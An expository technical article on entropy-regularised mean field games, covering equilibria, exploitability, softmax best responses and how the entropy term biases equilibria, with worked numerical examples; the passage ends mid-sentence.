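# Entropy-regularised mean field games: how the entropy term changes the Nash equilibrium and when the change matters

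## Mean field games and their equilibrium

A mean field game is a mathematical model of strategic behaviour in a very large population of similar players. Each player's reward depends on what the population is doing (how crowded a road is, how far an infection has spread), and no single player is large enough to change that. Solving the model means finding an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour. An entropy-regularised mean field game adds to every player's reward a bonus for choosing at random. The bonus makes equilibria easier to compute, but it also changes the game, so the new equilibrium may differ from the original one.

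### From many players to one

Game theorists usually solve a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) pointed out in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that in large dynamic games, the standard approach requires each player to know the state of every other player. Djete and Touzi (2026) write in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that computing and characterising the equilibrium both quickly become intractable as the number of players grows.

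The solution resembles a method from physics, which replaces the pull of all the other particles in a gas on one particle with an average, the mean field. Huang and colleagues applied the same approach to games in which any one player has a negligible influence on any other, but the population's combined effect on each player is significant. A modeller can therefore hold the population's behaviour fixed, work out the best strategy for one representative player facing it, and then check that a population of such players would generate the assumed behaviour. Lasry and Lions developed the same idea independently and named it. In their *Mean field games* (2007), rational players with limited information choose their strategies based on global quantities that everybody's actions produce.

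*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing a busy square. She anticipates how the crowd will move and plans a path around the congestion, treating the crowd's movement as fixed. She is part of the crowd, but when it is huge, her own detour barely affects how it moves.

Both founding papers use differential equations in continuous time. Much of the later work on computing equilibria uses a finite, discrete-time version, which is easier to state and contains the same ideas.

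### The finite model

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, …, T−1. At each step a player occupies one of finitely many states s and picks one of finitely many actions a. The transition law P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) is the probability of moving to state s′, and r(s, a, μₜ) is the reward for that step. Both may depend on the mean field μₜ, where μₜ(s) is the share of the population in state s at time t. In one-shot games, which have no states, the mean field is the distribution over actions.

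Guo and Laurière's epidemic model is an example of a mean field game. Each player is either susceptible or infected, and chooses at each step whether to socialise or keep their distance. A susceptible player who socialises catches the infection with probability w·μₜ(infected), while one who distances does not catch it. Infected players recover with a fixed probability ρ. Each step spent infected costs 1, and each step of distancing costs a fixed amount. With w = 0.5 and a fifth of the population infected, socialising carries a 10% risk of infection. The infected share depends on how everyone else has behaved, so each player's best choice does too.

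A policy π is a rule for acting: πₜ(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s at time t. Deterministic rules are the special case where one action has probability one. Against a fixed mean field μ = (μ₀, μ₁, …), a policy earns the expected total reward

J(π, μ) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) ].

With μ fixed, maximising J means solving a Markov decision process for one agent. Some authors use an infinite horizon and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. They then usually look for a stationary solution, which consists of one policy and one population distribution that stays the same from step to step.

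A policy also produces a mean field, M(π), when everybody follows it. It starts from the given initial distribution μ₀ and moves forward by

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

Individual luck averages out in an infinite population, so M(π) is deterministic even though no player's own path is.

### Equilibrium as a fixed point

A classical equilibrium, also known as a mean field Nash equilibrium, is a pair (π, μ) that meets two conditions:

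- Optimality: J(π, μ) ≥ J(π′, μ) for every policy π′.
- Consistency: μ = M(π).

A policy that meets the first condition is a best response to μ. The second condition rules out expectations that become false when everyone acts on them. For example, if every driver takes the back road because they expect it to be empty, each is responding optimally to that expectation, but the road will be crowded.

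The two conditions can be written as one. If everybody responds optimally to a mean field μ, the mean field that results is Γ(μ) = M(BR(μ)), where BR(μ) is a best response to μ and Γ is called the equilibrium map. An equilibrium mean field is a fixed point of this map, so Γ(μ) = μ. When several policies are best responses to μ, Γ(μ) is a set of possible mean fields, and a fixed point is a μ that belongs to Γ(μ). Guo and Laurière prove that the finite-horizon model has at least one equilibrium whenever P and r vary continuously with the mean field. Their theorem allows randomised policies because an equilibrium may not exist without them.

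Cui and Koeppl (2021) use a small game to show why in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*. All players start in the centre and move left or right at the same moment. Each then receives a penalty equal to the share of the population that went the same way. If 60% are expected to go left, the penalty is 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so every player's best response is to go right. The whole population is then on the right, where the penalty is 1, so every player's best response is to go left. Repeating the calculation moves the entire population back and forth forever. Only an even split is stable, and players who all follow the same deterministic policy cannot produce it.

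At the even split, each side has a cost of 0.5, so a player does equally well by going left for certain or tossing a coin. But the equilibrium holds only if the population divides exactly in half, and the reward gives players no reason to randomise in that proportion. A program that breaks ties in favour of the left would send everyone left, and the population would start swinging between the sides again.

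### Exploitability

Since an algorithm rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, researchers need a measure of how badly a policy misses. The usual one is exploitability, the most that one player could gain by deviating while the rest of the population carries on:

Expl(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, M(π)) − J(π, M(π)).

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π and the mean field it produces form a classical equilibrium. In the left-or-right game, suppose everyone goes left with probability p ≥ 1/2. The average penalty is p² + (1−p)², while a deviator who always goes right incurs a penalty of only 1−p. Exploitability is the difference, p(2p−1), which is 0 at the even split, 0.12 when p = 0.6, and 1 when everyone goes left. Repeated best response therefore keeps exploitability at 1, its largest value in this game, however long it runs.

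Exploitability is measured in units of reward, so a low value means that players have little to gain by deviating. The policy may still be far from an equilibrium policy, because very different policies can earn almost the same reward.

### What the equilibrium says about a finite population

Real populations are finite, so the mean field equilibrium is useful only if we can learn something from it about games with N players. The usual test is to give all N players the equilibrium policy, replace the mean field with the actual distribution of their states, and ask how much any one player could gain by switching policies. If the gain is at most ε, the players are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Cui and Koeppl prove that if P and r are continuous in the finite model, ε can be made arbitrarily small by taking N large enough.

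For the rate, Huang and colleagues showed in their continuous-time model that the gain is at most of order 1/√N, plus a term for any mismatch between the actual mix of player types and the assumed one. With a single type the second term disappears. The square root is sampling noise. If 100 players each toss a fair coin to choose a side, the share going left typically misses one half by about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 players it misses by about half a point. Rewards that vary smoothly with the share are off by a proportionate amount. (The left-or-right game is kinder than the general bound. If the others toss fair coins, both sides have the same expected cost for any N, and deviating gains nothing.)

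How large a population is large enough depends on the dynamics. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out the dependence for the finite model. They assume that P and r are Lipschitz in the mean field, meaning that a small shift in the population changes them by at most a fixed multiple of the shift. Let L be the largest factor by which one time step can magnify a gap between two population distributions under the same policy. The gain from deviating is then at most of order

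T² (1 − Lᵀ) / ((1 − L) √N),

or T³/√N when L = 1. For L below one, the factor involving L stays bounded as the horizon grows. For L above one it grows exponentially, because each step amplifies the initial sampling noise. If the transition law ignores the mean field, as in the left-or-right game, amplification cannot happen. In the epidemic it can: when few people are infected and everyone socialises, the infected share grows by a factor of nearly 1 + w − ρ per step, which exceeds one whenever infection outpaces recovery.

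A tighter proof would not remove this limitation. Yardim and colleagues construct a six-state game in which one player can gain an amount proportional to T unless N is at least of order 2ᵀ, which exceeds a billion at thirty steps. In the discounted stationary model, they bound the error by a term of order 1/((1−γ)³√N), provided that no time step magnifies gaps between distributions. Without that condition, the error can shrink as slowly as N^(−log₂(1/γ)). At γ = 0.9 the exponent is about −0.15, so a thousandfold larger population reduces the error by a factor of about three, compared with about thirty-two at the 1/√N rate.

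The term "approximate" needs two further qualifications. First, in the finite-model results, the deviating player may use only policies that depend on time and that player's own state, a restriction Guo and Laurière build into their theorem. Second, most bounds control only the average gain from deviating, so a rare player with an unusual starting position could still gain a lot. Djete and Touzi address this by proving that the gain tends to zero uniformly over all players whose starting points lie in a region that expands with the population, and over all players under a stronger continuity condition. Their theorem does not give a rate of convergence. They also note that the uniform and averaged notions coincide when the state space is compact, which covers every game with finitely many states.

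An equilibrium of the mean field game gives an approximate equilibrium of the large finite game, but Guo and Laurière point to known counterexamples showing that equilibria of the N-player games do not always converge to a mean field equilibrium.

### Adding entropy

Shannon entropy is a number that measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over actions it is

ℋ(p) = − Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

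with natural logarithms and with 0·log 0 counted as zero. Take two actions. Choosing one of them for certain has entropy 0, a 90–10 split has entropy 0.325, and an even split has entropy log 2, or about 0.693, the most that two actions allow.

The regularised game replaces the reward at each step with r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) + η ℋ(πₜ(· | sₜ)), where the weight η is the temperature. Setting η to zero recovers the classical game, and a large η makes the entropy term outweigh the reward. Cui and Koeppl use a slightly more general form, a relative entropy penalty for departing from a reference policy q. When q is uniform, this form differs from plain entropy only by a constant. A regularised equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that meets the same optimality and consistency conditions as before, with the new objective in place of J.

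Cui and Koeppl introduced the entropy term to get convergence in games where repeated best responses oscillate or cycle. Others use it to establish that an equilibrium exists. There may be no equilibrium when players' preferences over the future change as time passes, and *Equilibrium for Time-inconsistent Mean Field Games* (2026) uses a small entropy term to obtain one under weaker assumptions.

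Because the left-or-right game is symmetric, the even split remains an equilibrium when the entropy term is added, and players who were indifferent now strictly prefer to toss the coin. If the left side is a little more pleasant, the classical equilibrium puts more than half of the population there, while the entropy bonus still pulls towards one half. The term therefore changes each player's incentives, and since each player responds to all the others, the effect on the population need not match the effect on one player. The remaining questions are what changes when every player's objective includes entropy, and when the change is small enough to ignore.

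## How entropy changes one player's best response

With the mean field fixed, a single player faces an ordinary decision problem. Under the classical objective, the player's best response is any action with the highest value, or any mixture of such actions if several tie. With an entropy term added, the player has exactly one best response, which gives every action positive probability.

### A single choice

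Let Q(a) be the value of action a against the fixed mean field. In a one-shot game this is simply the reward. The player chooses a distribution p over n actions to maximise

Σₐ p(a) Q(a) + η ℋ(p).

To solve this, define

Z = Σₐ exp(Q(a)/η) and σ(a) = exp(Q(a)/η) / Z.

The numbers σ(a) are positive and sum to one, so σ is itself a policy. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = η log Z + η log σ(a), and putting this into the objective turns it into

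η log Z − η Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/σ(a) ).

The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy of p with respect to σ, which is never negative and equals zero only when p = σ. The unique best response is therefore σ, the softmax policy, and the most the player can achieve is η log Z, or written out,

η log Σₐ exp(Q(a)/η).

This expression is the log-sum-exp of the action values. The identity is also called the Gibbs variational principle, and *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on it.

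The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(gap/η), where the gap is the first action's value minus the second's. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, the player chooses the better one with probability 98% at η = 0.25, 73% at η = 1 and 56% at η = 4.

No action has probability zero in the best response, because the slope of the entropy function is infinite at zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unused action always raises the entropy term by more than it lowers the expected reward. *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2020) allows any strongly concave bonus (one that curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), which makes the best response unique. But some of these bonuses, such as a quadratic one, can give a bad action zero probability.

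The log-sum-exp is at least the highest action value and at most that value plus η log n, which it reaches when all n actions tie. Entropy supplies at most η log n of this total, so the player gives up at most η log n of ordinary reward by using the softmax policy. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) describes this loss as a trade-off for a smoother problem that is easier to solve.

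As η goes to infinity, the softmax policy approaches the uniform distribution whatever the action values are. As η goes to zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum action value and the policy approaches a uniform distribution over the best actions, a limit that *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes. This second limit holds when the action values stay fixed as η shrinks. They do in a single choice, but over several periods they change with η.

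### Several periods

With more than one period, the player solves the problem backwards from the end, as in the classical case. Set V_T(s) = 0 for every state, and for t = T−1, T−2, …, 0 compute

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a, μₜ) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, μₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

Vₜ(s) = η log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)/η),

πₜ(a | s) = exp( (Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)) / η ).

This is the soft Bellman recursion. The classical version is the same except that it has maxₐ Qₜ(s, a) on the second line. In the last period, the player faces the single-choice problem already solved. One period earlier, the value of each possible next state is known, so the player again faces a single-choice problem, and so on back to the start. Each of these problems has one solution, so the policy is unique.

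The recursion carries over to infinite horizons. With discounting, Vₜ₊₁ is multiplied by a factor γ. When players instead maximise their long-run average reward, Akbaş and colleagues show that the equation determines the action values only up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to every action value does not change the softmax policy.

### Future entropy counts as reward

When deciding where to go, the player weighs future entropy against reward, because Vₜ₊₁ includes all the entropy that the player expects to collect later. Treating the softmax policy as the classical best response plus noise is therefore roughly right for a single choice but wrong over several periods.

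Suppose one state has ten actions and another has only one, and every action gives reward v and ends the game. The first state is worth v + η log 10, or about v + 2.3η, and the second is worth v. The player will give up as much as about 2.3η of real reward to reach the first state instead of the second. In the classical game, the player is indifferent between the two states.

Economists found this effect in models of consumer choice. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) describes a school leaver who can go to college and then choose between two jobs, or start work at once and stay in one job. If all the jobs are equally good and college pays as well as working in the first period, an entropy-seeking player goes to college with probability 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ), which is close to two thirds when the discount factor γ is near one, even though the option of a second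 job adds nothing to the reward. Discounting also makes such players prefer to choose a future outcome now rather than later, because they then receive the entropy bonus sooner.

The number of available actions can strongly affect the player's best response. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) considers a player at a fork. One branch leads straight to the finish, and the other passes through a junction with n exits that all lead to the same finish. Every route gives the same reward. The entropy bonus raises the junction's value by η log n, so the player takes the direct branch with probability 1/(n+1), which is 10% for nine exits. This probability doesn't depend on the temperature η, because the bonus and the gap in value needed to sway the player both shrink in proportion to η. Even in the limit as η goes to zero, the probability stays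 at 10%, rather than the 50% that an even spread over the best actions at the fork would give.

The damage is worse when a player can keep collecting entropy by not finishing. Mohammadpour and colleagues tested this on a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the player reaches the far corner, with η = 0.4 and γ = 0.99. Each added dimension brings two more actions, one in each direction. Beyond six dimensions, the time to reach the corner became very long. This is about where one would expect the threshold, since twelve actions give a bonus of up to 0.4 log 12 ≈ 0.99 per step, just under the penalty, while fourteen give up to 0.4 log 14 ≈ 1.06, so the bonus for wandering at random exceeds the penalty.

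The entropy bonus depends on how close the actions are in value as well as on how many there are, since a bad action adds almost no entropy. In Cui and Koeppl's version of the epidemic game, a player has the same two actions, socialising and distancing, whether susceptible or infected. Distancing lowers the reward by 0.5 per step in both states, and an infected player gains nothing from it. At η = 0.5, a susceptible player who is indifferent between the two actions gets 0.5 log 2 ≈ 0.35 on top of the better action's value. An infected player, for whom distancing is worse, gets 0.5 log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.16. The entropy term thus adds about 0.19 per step to the advantage of staying healthy, while infection itself lowers the reward by 1 per step.

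An entropy bonus can reverse a player's ranking of two states. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which the first move leads to a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the available actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. A classical player goes to the good state and picks a winning action. If η = 1 and we count the actions as ten equal blocks to keep the arithmetic finite, the good state is worth about 1, because only one block earns 1 and the others lose too much to add value. The bad state is worth −1 + log 10 ≈ 1.3, so the player prefers it. The player prefers the good state again once η falls below about 0.87.

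Zhang and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm with an entropy objective, on the continuous version of the problem, and it learned actions that lead to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation, which they ran without that objective, chose correctly. The exact solution of the regularised problem also prefers the bad state, so poor exploration was not the cause. They also prove that adding states to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-seeking player behave in any desired way at a chosen state, without changing the classical optimum. The construction is artificial, and they point out that entropy works well on many standard tasks. Tasks that demand precision are at risk. For example, soft actor-critic failed in their tests at flying a quadrotor under realistic dynamics, while proximal policy optimisation succeeded.

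### Reference policies and how the actions are listed

Plain entropy treats the uniform distribution as the natural way to behave when nothing is at stake. A modeller can choose a different starting point by replacing ηℋ(p) with the penalty

−η Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ),

where q is the reference policy. The earlier derivation goes through with Z = Σₐ q(a) exp(Q(a)/η). The best response and its value become

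π(a) = q(a) exp(Q(a)/η) / Z and η log Σₐ q(a) exp(Q(a)/η).

The weights qₜ(a | s) enter the sum in the soft Bellman recursion in the same way. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) derives the counterpart for average rewards. Cui and Koeppl require q to give every action positive probability, since the penalty for playing an action with q(a) = 0 would be infinite. At high temperatures the player now plays close to q instead of randomising uniformly, while at low temperatures the player still approaches classical optimality.

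With a uniform q, the bonus in a state with n actions is η log n smaller than with plain entropy, which affects decisions when the number of actions varies from state to state. The state with ten equal actions is then worth v, the same as the state with one, so the school leaver goes to college with probability one half.

A uniform reference policy also has drawbacks. If a state offers one action worth v and another that is far worse, its value is about v − 0.69η, so players will give up some reward to avoid having the second action. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this as an aversion to making mistakes. A uniform reference also doesn't help in the example from Zhang and colleagues, because both states there have the same range of actions and so their values fall by the same η log 10.

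A more basic difficulty with uniformity is that the probabilities depend on how the actions are listed, even in a single choice. Suppose L and R both have reward v, so the softmax policy plays each with probability 1/2. If L is listed twice, as when a driver's options are "back road, left lane", "back road, right lane" and "main road", each of the three entries gets probability 1/3, and the player plays L with probability 2/3. The classical problem is essentially unchanged, since L and R still have the same reward and the player is still indifferent. In general, listing an action twice has the same effect on the odds as adding η log 2 to its reward.

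| Objective, with L listed twice | Probability of going left | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 2/3 | v + η log 3 |
| Relative entropy, q = 1/3 on each entry | 2/3 | v |
| Relative entropy, q = 1/4 on each copy of L and 1/2 on R | 1/2 | v |

The problem disappears in the last row, where q divides an action's original weight among its copies, so that together they contribute to Z exactly what the single action did. This works for any values and any temperature, and in the multi-period recursion too. However, the modeller must decide which actions are copies of one another and how much weight to give each group. Copies are rarely exact in a real model, so this decision is a substantive assumption about how players behave when they have no reason to prefer one action over another.

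Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a more mechanical correction, which divides the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions there. The largest possible entropy bonus is then the same in every state with more than one action. At their fork, the player still favours the junction, taking the direct branch with probability 1/3, but this bias no longer grows with the number of exits n.

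### Boltzmann policies

A softmax policy can also arise without any entropy in the objective. Computing the ordinary action values with the classical recursion, which uses the maximum, and then applying the softmax formula to them gives a Boltzmann policy. Cui and Koeppl define this policy alongside the regularised best response. The two coincide in their one-shot games because there is no future entropy to include in the action values.

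Over several periods, the Boltzmann player and the entropy-seeking player behave differently. At the fork with nine exits, both branches have the same ordinary value, so a Boltzmann player takes each with probability 1/2, while the entropy-seeking player takes them with probabilities 1/10 and 9/10. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary values of the two states are 1 and −1, and at η = 1 a Boltzmann player heads for the good state about 88% of the time. Listing an action twice still raises its probability, because the final softmax step gives each entry its own weight.

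A Boltzmann policy is generally not the best response under either the classical or the regularised objective, because it uses the ordinary action values. These assume that the player will act optimally from the next step onwards, but a Boltzmann player will keep randomising. Suppose one action in a state gives a reward of 1 and nine others give 0. The state's ordinary value is 1, but at η = 1 a Boltzmann player who arrives there receives only e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23 on average. Given a choice between this state and a certain reward of 0.5, the player would still choose the state more often.

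Boltzmann policies are appealing partly for practical reasons. When Cui and Koeppl estimated action values with neural networks in large problems, the exponentials in the soft recursion quickly ran into the limits of computer arithmetic, so they used Boltzmann policies for those experiments. The literature often calls both methods "entropy regularisation", so a reported result may concern a game with a changed objective or one in which only the rule for choosing actions has changed.

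### Penalties for moving away from the last policy

Many learning algorithms contain a relative entropy term that serves another purpose. At each round k, the algorithm penalises departures from its own previous policy πₖ, which takes the place of q. With fixed action values, each round gives

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a) exp(Q(a)/η).

Starting from the uniform policy, k rounds multiply k such factors together and give a softmax policy with temperature η/k. If two actions have values 1 and 0 and η = 1, the better action has probability 73% after one round, 95% after three and 99.995% after ten. The coefficient η affects how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up, because the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing.

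Neu and colleagues identify this scheme with mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. They use this connection to prove that the exact version of trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, converges to the classical optimum for a single decision-maker. With a fixed reference policy and the same η, an algorithm would converge to a softmax policy instead.

In a game, the action values change as the population responds, so the calculation for one player is not enough to prove convergence. *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) proves it for games where the transition law does not depend on the mean field and the rewards satisfy a monotonicity condition, which loosely means that players earn less where others crowd together. Each round of the method solves a complete regularised game with the previous policy as reference,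 and the policies approach the set of classical equilibria even though η stays fixed. Cui and Koeppl's technique of updating the reference policy between runs relies on the same mechanism.

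## How far the regularised equilibrium lies from a classical one

When every player switches to a softmax policy, the population's behaviour changes, which changes the rewards, and the players then adjust to them. A regularised equilibrium is a point where the players have no reason to adjust further. We can measure its distance from a classical equilibrium in the policy, in the mean field or in exploitability, and these distances can differ by a factor of a hundred in the same game.

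### Definition and existence

Given a temperature η > 0 and a reference policy q that gives every action positive probability, a regularised equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) with

πₜ(a | s) = qₜ(a | s) exp( (Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)) / η ) and μ = M(π).

Q and V solve the soft Bellman recursion for the mean field μ, so π is the softmax best response to μ, which π produces.

Each mean field has only one regularised best response, so the equilibrium map is an ordinary function, Γ_η(μ) = M(BR_η(μ)). Cui and Koeppl use this to give a short existence proof. If P and r are continuous in the mean field, then so is every step of the recursion, because it involves only sums, products, exponentials and logarithms of positive numbers. The step from the policy to its mean field is continuous for the same reason. Γ_η therefore maps the closed, bounded and convex set of mean fields continuously into itself, so it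 has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The proof works at every positive temperature.

The same argument covers stationary equilibria with discounting, which *Provable Fictitious Play for General Mean-Field Games* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2020) defines with plain entropy. For a finite state space, we replace M with the map that moves the population one step under the softmax best response to μ. This map is also continuous, and its fixed points are the distributions that stay the same from step to step.

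In *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026) prove that an equilibrium exists in a harder case, where several populations interact and each prepares for the worst plausible behaviour of the others. They describe a policy by how often it uses each action in each state. The regularised objective is concave in these frequencies, so they can apply Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set-valued maps.

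Neither theorem guarantees that there is only one fixed point, and some games have several regularised equilibria.

### When the two equilibria coincide

A regularised equilibrium is also a classical one only if the reference policy q is itself a classical equilibrium. To see this in a one-shot game, suppose π is both. It plays every action with positive probability because it is a softmax policy, and a classical equilibrium plays only actions with the highest reward. All actions must then have the same reward, so the exponential factors in the softmax formula cancel, leaving π = q.

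The argument extends to several periods. If π uses every action and is classically optimal, every policy earns the same reward against μ. Policies then differ only in the penalty for departing from q, so π must equal q in every state that the population visits. Conversely, if q is a classical equilibrium, it is also a regularised equilibrium at every temperature, since it maximises the reward and incurs no penalty.

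With plain entropy, a regularised equilibrium at any positive temperature coincides with a classical one only in games where uniform randomisation is already a classical equilibrium.

### Three one-shot games

Let players choose between L and R, let p be the share choosing L, and let d(p) be the reward of L minus the reward of R. With plain entropy, the odds of choosing L are exp(d(p)/η), so an equilibrium share solves

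log( p/(1−p) ) = d(p)/η.

The left-hand side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. If d never increases with p, meaning that L does not become more attractive as more people choose it, the equation has exactly one solution.

**(a) Crowding on both sides.** Let the payoff be −p on L and −2(1−p) on R, so that R congests twice as fast. Then d(p) = 2 − 3p, and the classical share is 2/3, where both sides have a payoff of −0.667. The regularised share is 0.647 at η = 0.1 and 0.571 at η = 1.

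In the classical equilibrium, the rewards are exactly equal and players happen to divide two to one. Softmax players divide two to one only if L is better by η log 2. The population must therefore move until L has roughly that advantage. Setting 2 − 3p equal to η log 2 gives

p ≈ 2/3 − 0.231η.

The shift is roughly proportional to η when η is small. The formula gives a shift of 0.0023 at η = 0.01, which matches the exact solution, and 0.023 at η = 0.1, where the exact shift is 0.020. It fails at η = 1 because the share cannot fall below one half.

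The shift would be much larger if the population did not respond. With the mean field fixed at 2/3, the two options are equally good, so a single softmax player chooses each with probability 1/2, however small η is. This differs from the classical policy by 0.167. But when everyone does the same, R becomes more crowded and L less crowded, which draws players back to L. At η = 0.1, this feedback removes almost nine tenths of the change. A steeper d strengthens the feedback and reduces the bias.

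**(b) One side always better.** Let L be better by d(p) = 3 − 2p. This advantage is at least 1 whatever the others do, so everyone chooses L in the classical equilibrium (p = 1). In the regularised equilibrium, the share that wrongly chooses R is about exp(−1/η) when η is small. That share is 0.0045% at η = 0.1 and rises to about 20% at η = 1 (p = 0.80).

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 therefore cuts the error by a factor of more than 4,000, whereas the same change in game (a) cuts it by a factor of less than 5. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that exponential decay is the general pattern for one player in a fixed environment. Let Δ be the smallest total reward that a player can lose by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally afterwards. They show that the lost reward shrinks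 like exp(−Δ/η), up to a power of 1/η, and prove a lower bound of the same form. The policy's divergence from an optimal one shrinks in the same way.

That result also applies to game (b), because the advantage of L is always at least 1. It gives no guarantee in game (a), where the two rewards must be equal at equilibrium, so there is no gap Δ to suppress mistakes.

In an intermediate case, L is better by 2 − 2p. Everyone still chooses L in the classical equilibrium, but its advantage falls to zero when they all do. The regularised equilibrium puts 10.6% of players on R at η = 0.1 and 2.0% at η = 0.01. This error is larger relative to η than in game (a), and it falls more slowly than η.

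**(c) The symmetric game.** In the left-or-right game, d(p) = 1 − 2p, so with a uniform reference policy the even split is the only solution at every temperature and there is no bias. If the reference policy q instead puts 80% on L, the regularised share on L is 0.56 at η = 0.1 and 0.72 at η = 1.

In all of these games, the regularised share lies between the reference share and the classical one. With more than two actions, an action's share can fall outside that range. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 regardless of what others do, the second has a share of 0 in the classical equilibrium and about 1/3 at very high temperatures, but 0.38 at η = 0.2.

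### A bound on exploitability

In each of these games we had to solve for the equilibrium to find the bias. We can bound exploitability without solving for the equilibrium or assuming anything about how players affect one another.

Let H(π, μ) be the total entropy that a player expects to collect by following π against μ. Over T periods with |A| actions, it is at least 0 and at most T log|A|. If (π, μ) is a regularised equilibrium with plain entropy, then for every deviation π′,

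J(π, μ) + ηH(π, μ) ≥ J(π′, μ) + ηH(π′, μ).

Rearranging gives

J(π′, μ) − J(π, μ) ≤ η[ H(π, μ) − H(π′, μ) ] ≤ ηT log|A|.

The last step drops H(π′, μ), which is allowed because entropy is never negative. Since the inequality holds for the best deviation too,

Expl(π) ≤ ηT log|A|.

With a discount factor γ, the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the bound becomes η log|A|/(1−γ). *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) states this version and allows for an inexact solution. If players could still gain up to δ in the regularised game, their exploitability in the classical game is at most δ + η log|A|/(1−γ). A proof that didn't use the fact that entropy is never negative would have to allow for an error of η log|A|/(1−γ) in both policies' rewards, which would double the second term.

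The proof never uses the way rewards depend on the population, so Jeloka and colleagues could apply it to their game of several cautious populations, where the limit for each population is again ηT log|A|. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) uses a similar argument for games with finitely many players. It bounds exploitability by combining the largest possible entropy with a measure of how far the players are from solving the regularised game.

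For two actions and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.069 in a one-shot game, 3.5 over fifty periods and 6.9 with γ = 0.99. The bound grows with the horizon, but players also earn more over longer horizons. Choosing η = ε/(T log|A|) guarantees an exploitability of at most ε. For ε = 0.1 over fifty periods with two actions, this gives an η of about 0.003.

The bound is somewhat loose. In a one-shot game with two actions, a softmax player whose better action leads by g loses g/(1 + exp(g/η)) on average. This loss is at most 0.28η, while the bound allows 0.69η. It peaks when g is about 1.28η, because a larger gap makes each mistake worse but also less likely. With ten actions, the worst case is 1.10η and the bound is 2.30η.

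### The bound with a reference policy

With a reference policy q, let D(π′, q) be the total relative entropy that a player expects to accumulate by following π′, added up over the states that π′ visits. The same rearrangement gives

J(π′, μ) − J(π, μ) ≤ η[ D(π′, q) − D(π, q) ] ≤ η D(π′, q).

If π′ is a best deviation, exploitability is at most η times the divergence of π′ from q. When there are several best deviations, the one closest to q gives the tightest bound. Müller and Cayci give the single-player version of this bound, which also applies in a game because exploitability is calculated with the mean field fixed.

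A good reference policy makes the bound much tighter. Suppose that the best deviation always takes one particular action. The bound per period is then 0.105η if q gives that action probability 0.9, 0.69η if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6η if it is 0.01. A confident but wrong reference policy therefore gives a looser bound than a uniform one.

Unlike the bound for plain entropy, this one can usually be computed only after the game has been solved, because the best deviation depends on the regularised mean field. Before then, a modeller can use only the worst case, ηT log(1/q_min), where q_min is the smallest probability that q gives to any action.

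### Low exploitability does not mean a similar policy

Suppose that L is better than R by 0.01, however many people choose it. In the classical equilibrium, everyone chooses L. In the regularised equilibrium with η = 0.1, the odds of choosing L are exp(0.1), so a share of only 0.525 chooses it. Almost half the population chooses R, but exploitability is only 0.475 × 0.01, or about 0.005.

| Game | Classical share on L | Share at η = 0.1 | Exploitability at η = 0.1 | Share at η = 1 | Exploitability at η = 1 |
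|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) L better by 2 − 3p | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.021 | 0.571 | 0.123 |
| (b) L better by 3 − 2p | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.802 | 0.277 |
| (c) L better by 1 − 2p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L better by 0.01 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.005 | 0.502 | 0.005 |

At η = 0.1, exploitability in the near-tie is a quarter of that in game (a), although the share on L is more than twenty times as far from its classical value.

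Crowding can rule out such cases. In a one-shot game, suppose that moving the population from μ to μ′ always changes the rewards against the direction of the move:

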